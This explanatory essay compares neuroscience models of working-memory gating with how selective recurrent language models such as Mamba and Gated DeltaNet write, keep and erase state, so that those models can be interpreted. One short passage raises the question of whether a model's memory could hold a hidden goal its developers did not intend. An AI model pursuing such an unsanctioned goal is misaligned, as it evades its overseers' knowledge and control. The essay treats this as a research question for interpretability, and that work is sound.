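# Interpreting what selective recurrent models write to memory, using models of working memory gating

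## What a recurrent model must decide to remember

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its recurrent state, from each item to the next. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state stays the same size however long the sequence is, so the network cannot keep everything it reads. In a selective recurrent model, such as Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, learned gates use each incoming token to set how much of it enters the state and how much of the older content fades.

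Neuroscientists study a similar problem in people and animals. Working memory is the small amount of information that a brain holds ready for a current task, and "gating" is the control over what enters it, what stays and what gets used. For decades, neuroscientists have run experiments that try to tell these operations apart. Researchers have mostly not tested whether those experiments can help interpret the memory of a recurrent language model.

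### Where Maya left her notebook

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) gives a small example of the difficulty. A model reads "Maya left her notebook in the kitchen before heading to work" and later has to answer where the notebook is. Suppose several pages about Maya's day at the office come in between. When the model reads "kitchen", nothing in the text marks the word as important. If the model has only a recurrent state, it must store something about the kitchen then and keep it while thousands of other tokens update the same numbers. Details such as the bus route, the lunch order and the names of Maya's colleagues all compete for space in that state.

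Transformers, the design behind most language models, get around this with attention. An attention layer keeps a separate entry for every earlier token and compares the question with all of them when it arrives. The entry for "kitchen" is still there, even if it seemed unimportant at the time. However, the memory this requires grows with the text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the sizes for single layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. At about 32,000 tokens, a layer of grouped-query attention (a common economical variety) holds 67.1 million numbers, while a Gated DeltaNet layer holds 0.55 million at any length.

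From each token, both kinds of layer compute a key, a value and a query, which are all lists of numbers. The value is the content to be stored, the key is the address it is stored under, and the layer uses the query to read content back. In Maya's case, the key might stand for something like "Maya's notebook" and the value for "kitchen". Real keys and values may not match phrases this neatly, which is much of the reason we need methods for interpreting them.

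An attention layer stores each key-value pair as a separate entry. Gated DeltaNet and its relatives, often called "linear attention", add each pair to one shared grid of numbers, the state. The change that one token makes to the grid is a write. A later query that resembles the stored key retrieves its value, along with traces of every other value whose key also resembles the query. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) describes retrieval as getting gradually worse once the grid is past its capacity, whereas some other memory systems discard whole entries. So "kitchen" gets fainter and more mixed with other values over time, rather than vanishing at a definite token. The state also contains no list of its contents for an investigator to read.

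Writes would pile up forever if nothing removed them. Decay shrinks the whole state, or one channel of it, at every step. Erasing is narrower: it removes the association stored under one particular key, for instance when Maya comes home and moves the notebook. A write gate sets how strongly the new content goes in. The word "selective" refers to the fact that these quantities depend on the input. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) credits Mamba's input-dependent parameters with a large improvement in recall at a fixed state size. (The equations for all of this come later.)

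### How much fits, and how much gets used

A recurrent model sometimes forgets an earlier fact because its state is full. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) starts from the observation that earlier facts get overwritten when many associations compete, and adds a small exact store beside the recurrent state. The store keeps the tokens that forced the largest corrections to the state, so the size of a write serves as a clue to what is worth keeping.

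But Lindqvist and Orvieto's measurements suggest that the memory of ordinary models is often far from full. They gave models random pairs of tokens and asked for the second member of each pair when the first came up again. The number of pairs a model could recall grew roughly in line with the size of its state, and the number of parameters made little difference. From this they predicted that one layer of the size they use in their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers on as many as 4,096 pairs, spread over a context of 16,000 tokens. A DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 of them, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

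Such a memory should easily hold one notebook. Yet when Lindqvist and Orvieto trained whole language models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary web text, the recurrent models did worse than a matching attention model on one kind of token. They predicted most tokens about as well, but fell behind when a rare token appeared for the second time, after the same preceding token as before, with at least 512 tokens in between. Their loss on these tokens was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, which means that they gave the correct token, on average, roughly half the probability that the attention model gave it.

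They attribute this to ordinary text, which gives a model little reason to learn this kind of recall. Only about 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. When they repeated sentences within the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context, recall improved without changes to the architecture or state size. These are small models, and random pairs are much simpler than language, so the exact capacity figures may not carry over to large systems. I still expect what a recurrent model remembers to depend on what it has learned to write and read, as well as on the size of its state.

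### Recurrent layers in current models

Most developers who use recurrent layers at scale also keep some attention layers. In these hybrid models, most layers carry an efficient fixed-size state, and a few can still look up individual earlier tokens. Efficiency is not the only reason to combine them. Merrill and colleagues argue that recurrent layers are weak at copying and recall, that transformers cannot robustly follow a situation that changes step by step, and that a hybrid can do things neither can do alone. Their Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. On RULER, a test of long-context ability, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, while the closely matched Olmo 3 scored 70.9 with the same method of extending the context. With a different method, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0.

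Hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, are harder to interpret. If a text says the notebook is in the kitchen, that information can reach the model's answer through the recurrent state or through an attention layer's entry for the word "kitchen". If an investigator finds no trace of the kitchen in the recurrent state, the model may still be able to retrieve the notebook's location through attention.

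These designs now appear in the strongest open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Of the 93 layers in its text backbone, 69 are recurrent (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). These layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which refines Gated DeltaNet by giving each channel its own decay. In the other 24 layers, a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query to attend to. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a score of 55 for the model from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

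According to Raschka, Ling 2.5 has seven recurrent layers for each attention layer, a higher ratio than Kimi's. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Qwen's model card for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lists 60 layers in 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer.

We cannot infer from the layer counts of open models whether closed models use recurrence. The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini do not release the weights, so outsiders cannot count the layers or record a recurrent state, if there is one.

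### Holding on and letting go

The neuroscience starts from a conflict that is only implicit in the example of Maya's notebook. Badre's blog post *Cognitive Control* gives the example of a phone that buzzes while its owner is driving. At home, the owner would pick it up out of habit. In the car, the owner has to keep the fact that they are driving in working memory, despite distractions from the road and the radio, so that it can override the habit. When the drive is over, that fact has to be cleared from working memory, or the owner will keep ignoring the phone at home.

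A working memory must therefore resist distraction and also change quickly. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, call these demands "mutually contradictory", and no fixed setting satisfies both. A memory that always admits new input loses its current context at the first distraction, while one that never does can't replace that context when it needs to. A gate resolves the conflict by switching between the two modes. Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, describes this as a division of labour in which the memory provides stability and the gate provides flexibility. Capacity is also limited, and Kessler and Verschooren (2025), in *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, put the human limit at around three to four items.

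Maintenance means holding goal-relevant information, and updating means replacing it when goals or circumstances change. Input gating controls what enters working memory, and output gating controls which stored items can influence the next action or thought. The driver needs both kinds of gating, because the driving context can sit in memory for an hour and matter only when the phone buzzes. A gating policy is the learned rule for when the gates open and close. Useful gates are also selective, so that someone making coffee can replace "fill the carafe" with "add the grounds" without changing the overall goal.

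The gates in the brain models resemble write gates and queries partly because the brain models drew on an earlier recurrent network. Hazy and colleagues trace the idea of separate gates for letting information in and out to the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. The shared terms are therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

Psychologists also disagree about whether updating always needs a gate. Kessler and Verschooren found that people who hold a single item update it quickly and automatically, just by attending to something new. Updating became slow and effortful when people had to remember which item belonged to which context, such as which letter went with the left-hand frame. The second case looks more like storing a value under a key, but the finding is about response times in people, not about Gated DeltaNet.

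### Reading a memory and changing it

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a model has stored. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in some documents with false ones and checked whether their models followed the edited text. With the same edited documents, a model with Kimi Delta Attention gave the replacement answer 14.4% of the time when asked the original question, and 60.3% of the time when prompted with the four words that came just before the answer in the document. Testing with only the original question would have greatly underestimated how much the model had stored.

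Researchers therefore look inside the network. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some variable from the network's internal activity. To probe for the notebook's location, they would run a model on many texts, record the state after each, train the classifier to tell "kitchen" from "car", and test it on new texts. If the probe succeeds, the state contains the location in a form that a simple classifier can read, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the internal activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. For example, they might take the state from a text in which Maya left the notebook in the car, put it into a model that has read that she left it in the kitchen, and see which answer the model gives.

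Neuroscience has both kinds of evidence. The counterpart of a probe appears in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* (Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank, 2021), which used scalp electrical recordings to decode which category of remembered item people needed on trials where the relevant category had just switched. Hazy and colleagues cite an intervention by M. Wang and colleagues (2013), who blocked one type of receptor in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. This stopped the persistent activity and made the monkeys worse at remembering locations.

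Interventions are much easier in a recurrent model than in a person, because the model's state is an exact set of numbers that a researcher can copy, overwrite or freeze. In one copying test, Lindqvist and Orvieto kept the state from gaining anything new by switching off all writing, erasing and decay while the model reproduced a passage, an intervention that is impossible in a person.

### Two questions

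The first question is whether research on working memory gating can show what a selective recurrent model stores. The tasks used in that research might help us tell whether a model failed to write information to memory, keep it there, or read it back. We could then use probes and interventions to check the diagnosis inside the network.

The second is whether the contents include anything more interesting than notebooks. They might include tracked context, which is a fact about the situation that the model infers and carries forward, such as that the user is a beginner. They might also include a hidden goal, which is an outcome that the model is disposed to pursue and that its developers did not intend or do not know about.

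Answering the first question would not settle the second. In Merrill and colleagues' definition of a Gated DeltaNet layer, the state begins as all zeros, so everything it later holds was written during the current text. The rules for writing are in the weights, which training fixed beforehand. The model must have the kitchen somewhere in its memory to answer correctly, but a goal could stay in the weights and affect every write without ever being stored in the state.

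## How the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia are thought to gate memory

The leading account of working memory gating grew out of research on movement. Before a person moves, neurons in the premotor cortex represent the planned movement, but at first they fire too weakly to cause it. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold the plan back and release it when the context is right. As *Cognitive Control* points out, this lets people think about an action without carrying it out.

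Frank, Loughry and O'Reilly extended the idea to memory in *Interactions between frontal cortex and basal ganglia in working memory* (2001). In their model, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds information, and the basal ganglia control when new information may replace it. In *Making working memory work* (2006), O'Reilly and Frank added a way for the gates to learn, in a model known as PBWM ("prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory"). LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model* lists its three main parts as the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia, and a dopamine system that trains the gates. PBWM is a simulation in which some steps copy well-established anatomy and others are guesses.

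### One update, step by step

PBWM divides the prefrontal cortex into stripes, which are groups of neurons that the model can update separately. Suppose one stripe in the earlier example of the driver holds the fact "driving". The neurons in that stripe excite one another, so they keep firing without further input. Hazy and colleagues describe two features of real prefrontal cells that help maintain this activity. NMDA receptors tend to keep active neurons active, while GABA-B channels stop silent neurons from starting to fire.

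Now the driver parks at home, and "driving" has to make way for "at home". In the model, this happens in four steps:

1. The upper layers of the stripe respond to the new input. They do this for every input, whether or not the stripe will store it, and their response fades when the input goes away.
2. The striatum, which is the entrance to the basal ganglia, receives signals about the input and the wider context. Each stripe has its own Go cells and NoGo cells there. If the Go cells are more active, the gate opens.
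3. The Go cells inhibit the output neurons of the basal ganglia. Those neurons normally fire all the time and keep the thalamus quiet, so inhibiting them sets the thalamus free.
4. The thalamus and the stripe excite each other. This burst of activity switches on the currents that maintain a memory in the stripe's deep layers, which take on whatever the upper layers are representing. The stripe now holds "at home".

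The gate can then close, and the stripe will keep its new content without help from the basal ganglia.

NoGo cells keep distractions from replacing what a stripe holds in memory. For example, the radio mentions a concert while the driver is still on the road. The upper layers of the stripe briefly represent the concert, but the NoGo cells are more active than the Go cells, so the output neurons of the basal ganglia keep inhibiting the thalamus and no burst follows. When the radio changes topic, the upper layers go quiet and the deep layers still hold "driving". Mutual excitation within the stripe, rather than the NoGo cells, maintains this memory.

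### Why one gate is not enough

Frank, Loughry and O'Reilly tested their model on the 1-2-AX task, which requires changing one item in memory while keeping another. People or models see a stream of digits and letters and have to spot a target. The target is an A followed by an X if the last digit was 1, or a B followed by a Y if it was 2. Many pairs of letters can go by before the next digit.

Two stripes are enough for the simple version below, in which letters always come in pairs. One stripe learns to store digits and the other learns to store the first letter of each pair.

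| Symbol | Digit stripe | Letter stripe | Target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens, stores 1 | shut, empty | no |
| A | shut, keeps 1 | opens, stores A | no |
| X | shut, keeps 1 | shut, keeps A | yes |
| B | shut, keeps 1 | opens, B replaces A | no |
| Y | shut, keeps 1 | shut, keeps B | no |
| 2 | opens, 2 replaces 1 | shut, keeps B | no |
| B | shut, keeps 2 | opens, stores B again | no |
| Y | shut, keeps 2 | shut, keeps B | yes |

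The pair B, Y appears twice in this sequence and is a target only the second time. To tell the two occurrences apart, the model must remember a digit from several symbols earlier. It never needs to store X or Y, because it can respond to them as soon as they appear.

With a single gate for the whole memory, the model cannot store the first A and also keep the 1. If the gate opens, A enters both stripes and replaces the 1. When X arrives, the memory contains the A but not the 1 needed to determine whether A and X are the pair to look for. If the gate stays shut, the memory keeps the 1 but has no record of whether the letter before X was A or B. Hazy and colleagues raise this problem for early models in which dopamine itself opened the gate. Dopamine reaches most of the prefrontal cortex at once, so it cannot easily update one item without changing the rest.

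A network could also do the task without separate stripes by storing "1 and A" as one combined item and rewriting its entire memory at every symbol, provided that it copied the digit correctly each time. The task therefore requires a memory that can keep some information while changing other information. Separate stripes are one way to do that, and they reduce the risk of copying errors because a closed stripe isn't rewritten.

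### How dopamine trains the gates

PBWM learns from reward when to open each gate, which is why the letter stripe opens for A and stays shut for X. Otherwise, the model would need a homunculus, a little person inside the head who knows the rules and works the gates.

The learning signal is the difference between the reward that the model receives, $r$, and the reward that it expected, $V$:

$$\delta = r - V$$

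A positive $\delta$ produces a burst of dopamine, and a negative one produces a dip. After each outcome, the expectation itself moves a little towards what happened, so a reward that the model has come to expect teaches it less. For a gate that opened recently, a simplified form of the learning rule is:

$$\Delta w_{\text{Go}} = \eta\,\delta\,e \qquad\qquad \Delta w_{\text{NoGo}} = -\eta\,\delta\,e$$

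Here $w_{\text{Go}}$ and $w_{\text{NoGo}}$ are the strengths of the connections from the current input and context to the stripe's Go and NoGo cells, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A burst strengthens the Go connections, making the gate more likely to open the next time that situation occurs, while a dip strengthens the NoGo connections. Because each input has its own connections, a stripe can learn to open for A and stay shut for 1.

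The remaining term, $e$, deals with delay. In 1-2-AX, the model has to store the digit long before any reward shows whether storing it was useful. When a gate opens, the connections involved keep a temporary mark, called an eligibility trace, and dopamine that arrives later changes only the marked connections. Suppose, for illustration, that the trace loses a tenth of its strength at every symbol and that the model gets a reward for identifying an X. The gate that stored A one symbol earlier has a trace of 0.9. The gate that stored the digit 12 symbols earlier has a trace of about 0.28, so it still gets credit, but less than a third as much.

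*Making working memory work* adds another solution, which uses the memory to bridge the delay. If the digit stripe still holds 1 when the reward arrives, a part of the model called the critic can associate the memory of 1 with reward, and so learn which prefrontal contents are relevant to the task. It can then trigger a dopamine burst as soon as the stripe stores a 1, without waiting for the target. This only works for gates that have already stored the right item a few times by chance.

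Neither solution reliably identifies which decision caused a failure. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly stores an item in one stripe but then reads out a different stripe. The answer is wrong, dopamine dips, and the model becomes less likely to repeat either decision, even though storing the item was right. With more stripes and items, more decisions could have caused the error.

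O'Reilly and Frank nevertheless found that PBWM compared favourably, on 1-2-AX and other working memory tasks, with networks that learn by backpropagation. Backpropagation, the method behind modern deep learning, calculates how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. The comparison included the LSTM, which also has gates, and the simple recurrent network, which has none. A simple recurrent network feeds a copy of its last internal state back in with the next input. According to Hazy and colleagues, it quickly loses any information it doesn't need within the next few steps, which is a serious handicap when it has to hold a digit across many pairs of letters.

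This was a good result for PBWM, because its gates learn from much less information than the LSTM's. The dopamine signal indicates only whether things went better or worse than expected. Hazy and colleagues also consider the LSTM's form of backpropagation hard to reconcile with known biology. But the comparison involved small networks and simple tasks, and it long predated Mamba and Gated DeltaNet. It showed that reward could train memory gates, but left open whether the brain trains its gates this way.

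### Choosing what to use

Besides storing the right items, a model has to control which of them affect its behaviour, which is called output gating. At the end of a 1-2-AX sequence, the model is holding a digit and a letter, and the digit has to determine which letter matters. In many models, including later versions of PBWM, a second set of gates handles output gating, so a stripe can keep its content without that content affecting behaviour.

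Input and output gates can use the same kind of circuit. Just as the striatum helps choose between planned movements in the premotor cortex, it chooses between items that the prefrontal cortex already holds in memory. *Cognitive Control* describes several such loops nested inside each other, with higher loops influencing lower ones. For the driver, a higher loop outputs the context "driving", which changes the action a lower loop releases when the phone buzzes, so the driver mutes the phone instead of picking it up.

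Nesting lets a loop towards the front of the brain hold a rule about when to use the contents of a loop further back, which a row of independent gates could not do. A 2012 model by Frank and Badre predicted that this front-to-back arrangement would improve performance specifically if the front regions controlled the output gates of the regions behind them.

### Looking for output gates in the scanner

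Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, tested the idea with 22 adults. On each trial, participants saw a digit, a letter and a symbol, one after another in an unpredictable order. The digit indicated which of the other two items were relevant. For example, 1 might mean only the symbol and 2 only the letter, while 3 always meant both. Participants then saw two options and pressed a button for the side that contained the relevant item or items.

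The order of the stimuli determined which gate could help. If the digit came first, participants could ignore the irrelevant item when it appeared and never store it, which is input gating. If the digit came last, they had to store both items and then pick one, which is output gating. The two orders also differed in how much participants had to remember. The trials with a 3 controlled for this, because participants had to hold both items wherever the digit appeared.

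Participants responded more slowly when the digit came last. They were slowest when it came last and picked out a single item, even slower than when they had to use both. This is odd if selecting an item takes time, since using both means selecting more. Chatham and colleagues suggest that opening one gate while keeping another closed may be harder than opening both, or that the NoGo signal for the unwanted item slows responses overall.

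They also looked at how response times varied from trial to trial, and explained their reasoning with an analogy to driving. A longer route adds about the same time to every trip, whereas red lights delay some trips much more than others and so widen the range of journey times. When the digit came last and both items mattered, fast and slow responses were delayed by similar amounts. When only one item mattered, a final digit delayed the slowest responses the most, as it would if participants sometimes had to wait for a gate.

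The same participants then did the task in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. A region just in front of the premotor cortex responded more strongly to a digit that came last, after controlling for order and memory load. Activity in part of this region also became more closely coupled with the caudate, a part of the striatum. These results fit the model, in which a frontal region holds the rule and the striatum uses it to let the right item through.

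The individual differences are harder to interpret. On trials that required participants to pick one of two stored items, those with more activity in the frontal region tended to respond faster on average (correlations of −0.46 in the left hemisphere and −0.52 in the right). Those with more caudate activity tended to have less stretched response times (−0.50 and −0.51). Chatham and colleagues suggest that the frontal region may maintain the rule while the caudate works the gate. But participants with stronger coupling between the two regions tended to have more stretched response times (0.45 and 0.56). If better gating makes responses more reliable, it isn't obvious why caudate activity and coupling should be related to response times in opposite ways.

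There are other reasons for caution. Although the caudate is thought to open the gate, it was no more active on average when the digit came last. Chatham and colleagues point out that fMRI may register a mixture of Go and NoGo activity, so the average could hide a real difference. The response times in these correlations also came from the earlier session outside the scanner. Inside the scanner, participants had a delay between the last item and the response options, and they were no longer slower on output gating trials, probably because they had finished choosing before the options appeared.

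The delay separated choosing an item from preparing a movement. Still, correlations across 22 people cannot show that the caudate controls the output of memory. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank later designed a task that varies input, output and motor gating independently.

### What the anatomy supports

There is solid evidence for much of this circuit. Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded persistent firing in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during the delays in memory tasks. The basal ganglia form many parallel loops with the frontal cortex, and neuroscientists widely agree that the basal ganglia act by releasing the thalamus from inhibition. Dopamine receptors are densest in the basal ganglia, and extensive evidence links dopamine there to learning. The idea of stripes comes from clusters of interconnected neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which are relatively isolated from neighbouring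 clusters.

PBWM goes further and gives each stripe its own gate. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia contain orders of magnitude fewer neurons than the frontal cortex, so if they do gate memory, each signal must control a large group of cortical neurons. This rules out a separate gate for every neuron, but it doesn't show that the gates correspond to the clusters. Hazy and colleagues list whether they do as an open question, along with whether the brain uses gating at all.

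They also question which gate the basal ganglia control. The thalamus sends two types of connection to the cortex. Core-type connections target the middle layers, including the deep part of layer 3, which contains many of the neurons that maintain memories. Matrix-type connections mostly target the top layer, where they can reach the branches of neurons that send signals out of the cortex. The basal ganglia connect most densely to parts of the thalamus that mainly send matrix-type connections. Their input is patchier to the mediodorsal nucleus, a part of the thalamus with many core-type connections to the prefrontal cortex.

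From this, Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly suggest that the basal ganglia may mainly control output, while the mediodorsal nucleus and the cortex control what enters memory without the basal ganglia. This would be a major change to PBWM, which Frank and O'Reilly originally created. The learning rule would stay mostly intact for output gates, but it would be unclear what trains the input gates. The two gates might also be hard to separate in practice, because one prefrontal area's output can be the input that another area stores.

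How long a gate stays open is also uncertain. In PBWM, a gate opens briefly and the stripe then sustains its own activity, whereas in some rival models the gate stays open for as long as the memory lasts. PBWM also assumes steady firing, but in some experiments activity during the delay rises and falls or seems to vanish, and temporary changes in the connections between neurons may store the information instead.

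### Storing more than one item in a stripe

Soni and Frank built a version of PBWM in which a stripe can hold a blend of several items instead of just one. They tested it on a task in which a person sees coloured bars at different angles and then reports the colour of the bar at a given angle. The model receives the bars one at a time and uses the angle to select where to store and look up a colour. Soni and Frank compare this to the keys and queries in a transformer.

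The new version has an extra layer that compares each incoming colour with the colours already in memory. If one is close enough, the layer merges the two, so two shades of green become a single intermediate green. Otherwise, it passes on the new colour almost unchanged. One stripe receives input from this merging layer and another receives the original colour. The gates learn from reward which stripe to use, so the model can learn to merge colours, or "chunk" them, more or less often.

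With two stripes and two colours to remember, chunking slightly reduced precision and brought little benefit. With three or four colours, the chunking model guessed less often and gave more precise answers than a model that could not merge colours. It learned to rely more on the chunking stripe as the number of colours grew. It also remembered a colour better when the other colours were similar to each other. For example, if the model merges two greens in one stripe, the other stripe is free to hold red exactly.

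With two colours, the model without chunking used both stripes on every trial, but with three or four it sometimes left a stripe empty. It could not store everything, so it often gave wrong answers, and the resulting dips in dopamine made it less likely to store anything. Soni and Frank call this "giving up". With more colours, both models did best when dopamine bursts had slightly more effect than dips, which helped them learn from rare successes. When dips had much more effect than bursts, even the chunking model stopped using its stripes well. Soni and Frank suggest that similar imbalances might contribute to memory problems in Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia, although they did not test patients.

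Extra stripes did not solve the problem. The chunking model still did better when both models had four stripes for four colours, enough for the other model to store them all. Soni and Frank then compared a chunking model with two stripes to an ordinary model with eight. The two-stripe model's answers were more often precisely right, though it also guessed slightly more. The eight-stripe model read out an average of 2.53 stripes at once, compared with 1.08 for models with two stripes, so its answers mixed the correct colour with others.

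The comparison excludes trials on which a model gave no answer, which were about 24% of trials for the two-stripe model and 12% for the eight-stripe model. It therefore does not show that two stripes were better overall.

Soni and Frank conclude that working memory capacity may depend on how hard it is to learn to manage a memory, more than on how much space there is. People can hold only three or four items, but the prefrontal cortex has vastly more clusters of neurons than that. To show why more stripes make learning harder, they calculate the chance that a model with random gates will store an item, avoid overwriting it and then read out the right stripe. With $n$ stripes and $N$ items, the chance is:

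$$\frac{(n-1)^{N-1}}{n^{N}}$$

This formula only partly supports the argument. For four items, the chance is about 6% with two stripes, 11% with four and 8% with eight, so it is highest when there is one stripe per item. More stripes make the right one harder to find but also reduce the risk of overwriting. The formula cannot explain why the ordinary model still performed poorly with four stripes. The evidence that the eight-stripe model read out several stripes at once is more convincing, because it shows directly how a larger memory can fail.

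Soni and Frank's models are loosely similar to Lindqvist and Orvieto's recurrent language models, in that training limited what both remembered before memory capacity did. But the causes differ, because training did little to reward long-range recall in the language models, whereas in Soni and Frank's models it strongly rewarded recall but could not assign credit to the right gates.

It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to people. The chunking model had one stripe for merged colours and a fixed rule for how similar two colours had to be to be merged. It started with random connections and trained for 50,000 trials, whereas a person can do the colour task after hearing the instructions, with almost no practice. Soni and Frank answer that people learn general gating policies as they grow up and only adjust them for a new task. If so, the difficulty of learning those policies from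 scratch may not explain why adults, who have had years of practice, still hold so few items in memory.

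## How selective recurrent models write, keep and erase

In PBWM, a gate either opens or stays shut, and reward trains it. In a selective recurrent model, a gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies the old content, the new content or both, and backpropagation trains it along with the rest of the network. What a token leaves in memory depends on both the gate and how the model combines it with the key, the value and the existing state. Researchers have changed the rule for combining them several times since the LSTM.

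### From the LSTM to Mamba

Each memory cell in an LSTM holds one number. In the form that most people now use, the cell follows this rule:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t \qquad\qquad y_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of the cell after item $t$ in the sequence, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate new content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much the cell contributes to the network's output, $y_t$. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original 1997 cell had no forget gate, so old content stayed in full and the network could clear a stored 5 only by adding −5. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate a few years later.

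An LSTM computes its gates from the current input and its own previous output, so it has to process a text one token at a time, even in training. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, computes them from the current input alone, and can therefore process many tokens in parallel during training. For a single number in the state, $h_t$, the rule is roughly:

$$h_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,B_t\,x_t$$

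The input is $x_t$, and $B_t$ is a weight that the model computes from it. The positive number $a$ is the same for every token. The important quantity is the step size, $\Delta_t$, which the model also computes from the input, as if each token lasted for a different amount of time. During a long step, the old content fades a lot and the new token has a large effect. If the step is close to zero, the state barely changes and the model in effect skips the token. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, describe the decay in later models of this family in the same way, with $a$ setting its strength and the step size acting as a switch that turns it on for some tokens.

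If $a$ and $B_t$ are both 1 and the input stays constant during the step, the exact solution needs only one gate, $g_t = 1 - e^{-\Delta_t}$:

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

Suppose this memory starts empty and the model stores a 4 with a gate of 0.9. Three distractors follow, each with the value 1. The table compares a gate that is nearly shut during the distractors with one that is partly open.

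| After | Distractor gate 0.05 | Distractor gate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| storing the 4 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| first distractor | 3.47 | 2.82 |
| second distractor | 3.35 | 2.27 |
| third distractor | 3.23 | 1.89 |

The last row understates the difference because each number includes a contribution from the distractors. The original 4 contributes 3.09 of the 3.23 with the nearly shut gate, but only 1.23 of the 1.89 with the partly open gate. The final state alone is not enough to separate the two contributions.

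Even a gate of 0.05 is far too open for Maya's notebook, since it halves the stored content about every 14 tokens. Keeping half of it for 1,000 tokens would require the gate to stay at about 0.0007. Under this rule, writing also erases, so the gate of 0.9 that stored the 4 would have removed 90% of anything already there. Mamba's state contains many such numbers, which can fade at different rates, so one strong write need not clear them all.

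### Writing to an address

Linear attention replaces the single number with a grid that the model can address by key. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, put the main rules into one notation. The simplest rule only adds:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top \qquad\qquad y_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The state $S_t$ has one row for each channel (entry) of the key $k_t$ and one column for each channel of the value $v_t$. The product $k_t v_t^\top$ has the same shape, and each of its entries is one key entry multiplied by one value entry. The layer reads out $y_t$ by multiplying the state by the query $q_t$. In the models below, keys have norm 1, so a model that stores a value in an empty state and then queries it with the same key gets exactly that value back.

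A language model has many of these grids. The largest models in *Muir* (Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer, 2026) have 24 layers with 16 heads each, and every head has its own 128-by-128 grid, so the model makes 384 separate writes for each token. The keys and values also mix in information from a few preceding tokens, so the write at "kitchen" is not only about that word.

Suppose the value is a single number. The model stores 5 under a key and then writes 2 under the same key, as it might when Maya moves the notebook. With additive writing, the model then reads back 7 instead of 2. Mamba-2 multiplies the whole grid by a decay factor $\alpha_t$ before it adds the new pair. This shrinks the 5, but shrinking it enough to read back a number close to 2 would also erase nearly everything else in the grid.

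DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which looks up the old value before it writes:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$$

The term $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is what the memory currently returns for this key, and $\beta_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1. In the example, the memory returns 5 and the new value is 2, so the difference is −3. With $\beta_t = 1$, the model adds −3 and later reads back 2. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, it adds −1.5 and reads back 3.5. The update is also one step of gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S^\top k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, so the state in effect learns a small lookup table as the model processes its input.

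The correction also changes what similar keys return. Suppose the model stores 5 under one key and then writes 2 at full strength under another, and the dot product of the two keys is 0.6. Before the second write, the second key returns 3, so the model adds −1 under it. The second key then returns 2, but the first returns 4.4 instead of 5. Additive writing would cause larger errors here, with the first key returning 6.2 and the second 5.

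### What actually enters the state

Under the delta rule, the write is distinct from the value. In the overwriting example, the value was 2, but the model added −3. *PACE* (Haller, Laitenberger and Akbik, 2026) calls this added quantity the delta value. It is the new value minus the value the decayed state already returns for the key, with the result multiplied by $\beta_t$. If a text repeats that the notebook is in the kitchen, the model may write almost nothing at the second mention, even if the key and value are the same as at the first. A small write can therefore mean that the model gave the token little weight or that the state already held the token's information. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to record the gate and the earlier state as well as the write.

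While trying to store the state of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models with fewer bits, Haller and colleagues found that its largest numbers clustered in columns, meaning that the same value channels were large across key channels. The columns disappeared when they recomputed the state with the channels of the delta value shuffled differently at every token, but stood out even more when they shuffled the entries of the keys instead. They concluded that some channels of the delta value stay large across many tokens and accumulate in the state.

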